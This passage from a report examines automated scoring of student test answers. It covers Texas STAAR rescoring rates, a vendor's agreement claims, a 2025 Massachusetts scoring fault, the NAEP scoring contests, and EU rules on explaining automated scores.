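The 58 per cent figure also does not show whether the engine or the human raters made more mistakes. Comparing them would require knowing how many of the contested scores came from each, which the published figures do not include. The next table shows the success rates implied by three possible splits, assuming each request concerned one score.

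| Contested scores that came from the engine | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 75% | 16% | 35% |

The last row applies if the engine's share of contested scores was about the same as its share of all scores. In that case, human scores would have been more than twice as likely as engine scores to rise on rescoring. This would not prove that the human raters were worse than the engine, because the system sends them the answers that are hardest to score.

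Unchallenged scores are not necessarily correct. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 per cent of open-ended reading answers had their scores changed. Nobody rescored the great majority of the other answers, and the random sample suggests that a second reader would have changed far more scores.

A separate review in 2026 raised the scores of about 27,200 students, but none of those scores came from the engine. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), experts checked questions that students answer with a number, word or phrase. For instance, they might decide to accept "ferst" where the correct answer was "first". Fixed rules score these answers, and although such rules are as transparent as scoring can be, they were still too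 strict. Once experts had changed a rule, they could apply it to everyone who had given the same answer, while a successful rescoring request helps only the student whose district submitted it.

### The dispute over the engine

Critics objected to how the state introduced the engine as well as to its scores. Some educators told The Texas Tribune (2024) that the decision had surprised them, although the agency had mentioned its interest to legislators in August 2022 and announced the plan in autumn 2023. A member of the State Board of Education wanted a long pilot first.

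In the first results, from autumn 2023, about 8 in 10 written answers on the English II test received no points, according to The Dallas Express. The agency said that scoring was not the cause and that many of the students were retaking the test.

Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024) defends the engine by citing a test on answers from spring 2023, which only people had scored at the time. The engine matched the human scores at least as often as the raters matched each other. This is good evidence that the engine could imitate raters on that spring's answers, but weaker evidence about the autumn, when the students were different. A blind human rescore of a random sample of the autumn zeros would have tested this directly.

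The dispute also reached the courts, because test results feed into the A to F ratings of schools and districts, and repeated low ratings can lead to a state takeover. In July 2025 an appeals court ruled against a group of districts. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that the court found the state's experts had supported the validity and reliability of automated scoring "in great detail". The high share of scores that rose after rescoring did not persuade the chief justice, who wrote that such questions "do not lend themselves to precise scores". The disagreement between human raters supports that point, but a single point can still decide whether a student passes.

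The agency's spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, told Menchaca that scoring the essays by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. Rachel White, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, sees the rise in rescoring requests as evidence of a "trust problem", whether a machine or a person gave the score. Her interpretation is plausible, but the requests also reflect greater awareness and the chance to improve a school's rating. In Dallas, officials estimated that rescoring had helped five schools raise their ratings by a grade.

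The rescoring procedure gives districts a new score without an explanation. This can correct the score on one answer, but teachers do not learn what the engine missed or whether it missed the same thing in other answers.

### A vendor's figure of 98.3 per cent

In November 2026 the company CoGrader announced that its prompted scorer, which teachers use for practice work, came within one point of the official score on 98.3 per cent of 1,764 STAAR answers, and on 99.7 per cent of the short ones. The announcement, EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), refers to essays in its headline, but judging by its figures, about three in five of the answers were short.

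Texas scores short answers out of 1 or 2, so a program that gave every answer 1 point would reach 100 per cent agreement within one point, higher than CoGrader. Texas allows two human raters to differ by one point on essays, and the company's chief executive calls this the state's standard, but on short answers an expert settles any difference.

Exact agreement, at 80.4 per cent, is more informative. CoGrader compares it with agreement of 63 to 75 per cent between two raters, but the test answers came from published scoring guides and training material. The state selects these answers because they clearly illustrate each score, so they should be easier to score than ordinary answers. The scorer's prompt also uses the published guides as examples, so unless CoGrader kept the test answers out of the prompt, some of the agreement could come from copying their scores. A fair test would use unpublished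 answers drawn at random and report QWK for each item.

### The scoring error in Massachusetts

A scorer that passed its tests can still fail in use. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com story, reports that a temporary technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the 2025 Massachusetts state tests. The state said the fault affected one or two students in each of 145 districts. These figures conflict, since 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district. Perhaps the state counted only students whose overall result changed.

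A teacher in Lowell found the problem in mid-July while reading students' essays alongside the preliminary results, according to Briefly's summary of the story. Two essays seemed to be off by one or two points. A third had received 0 out of 7, and the teacher thought it deserved 6. The contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others, and the problem was resolved in early August.

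The fault affected only 0.2 per cent of the essays, too few to change a statewide agreement statistic much, but some of the errors were very large. The state caught it because districts see preliminary results and can report discrepancies before the scores become final. Noticing the errors required no explanation from the software, since anyone who reads a good essay can see that a score of 0 is wrong. A readable record of the scoring would have been more useful to Cognia, which had to find out what had gone wrong and which other essays were affected.

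### National and international surveys

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US students and reports results for groups, so no student has an individual score to contest. But a small scoring bias could distort comparisons between years or groups. According to Measurement Incorporated's *MI Automated Scoring Most Accurate in NAEP Automated Scoring Challenge* (2022), people had scored every written NAEP answer up to February 2022.

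The US government has run two contests to test whether software could take over some of this scoring. In the first, more than two dozen teams scored reading answers from grades 4 and 8. They also had to show that their models were interpretable, test them for bias and estimate their cost. Five teams' entries had a QWK within 0.05 of the agreement between human raters.

The second contest, in 2023, covered ten mathematics questions. Entries had to come within 0.05 of human agreement on each question, and the standardised difference in scores between demographic groups could not exceed 0.10. The Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023) reports that in some cases machine and human scores agreed as closely as those of two human graders. According to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Peggy Carr, the commissioner responsible for NAEP,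 said the winners had also passed the fairness checks and described their results thoroughly.

Yet every entry fell short on interpretability, which had its own prize. A team can describe its results thoroughly and still be unable to show how its model arrived at a particular score. Teams could win the main prize on accuracy and fairness alone, so they had little reason to give up any agreement with human graders for a model that people could follow. Their failure therefore does not prove that an accurate and interpretable scorer was impossible.

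One winning team, from Amherst, proposed telling students the fewest edits that would make a wrong answer correct. This could be useful feedback, and a developer can check it by making the edits and scoring the answer again. But if the scorer relies on a keyword, the shortest edit may be just to add that keyword.

Officials drew optimistic conclusions from the contests. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) found that models had performed comparably to people on essays, reading and mathematics. A message from the government's education research institute, reposted by Sobieski, says that AI was not quite ready to score short answers accurately at the time of the 2012 competition but that the gap "has since closed". That may be true of many items, and the Texas figures support it for reading. But the claim is too broad, because on the ASAP-SAS question about Rose even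 the best fine-tuned models still agree with human graders far less than the graders agree with each other.

Officials were discussing "shadow scoring" for NAEP by November 2023, according to an agenda in the National Assessment Governing Board's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023). In shadow scoring, software scores the same answers as the human raters, but its scores do not count. This gives a testing programme evidence from live tests, like that from Texas's random sample, before any result depends on the software.

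International surveys must also score answers in many languages. TIMSS (2024), the technical report on an international survey of mathematics and science, describes both automated and human scoring in the 2023 round. The survey checks human raters for consistency within each country, between countries and over time, and an automated scorer for written answers would need to pass the same checks in every language. In 2024, Jung, Tyack and von Davier machine-translated answers to six questions from the 2019 round, scored them with neural networks, and found performance comparable to that of human raters.

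PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, has used a simpler method. If an answer is identical to earlier answers that people scored consistently, the software gives it the same score. Anyone can check the reason for such a score, but the method cannot score an answer that no student has written before.

### Legal duties to explain a score

European law can require some form of explanation, whereas the contests could only reward interpretability. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their developers must document them, make their output clear enough for users to interpret, and allow for human oversight. A person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can also ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

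The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for educational uses. The proposal would also delay the high-risk classification, on which the right to an explanation depends, so students probably could not rely on that right before the postponed rules apply.

Even when the right applies, it may not require a faithful explanation in Kim and colleagues' sense. An examination board could perhaps satisfy it without explaining how the software produced the score, by stating that software proposed the score, a person confirmed it, and the answer lacked one of the two ideas in the rubric.

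EU data protection law already applies, and in one respect it requires more. If software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that written exam answers can be personal data. In a credit-scoring case in February 2025, it held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough.

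A rationale that a language model writes after scoring might not meet that standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. AnalyticScore's "if instead" lines provide almost exactly this information for a short answer. A board with a black-box scorer could produce similar statements by changing the answer and scoring it again, but it would have to test each statement. This right may not apply if a person makes the final decision and does more than approve the machine's score.
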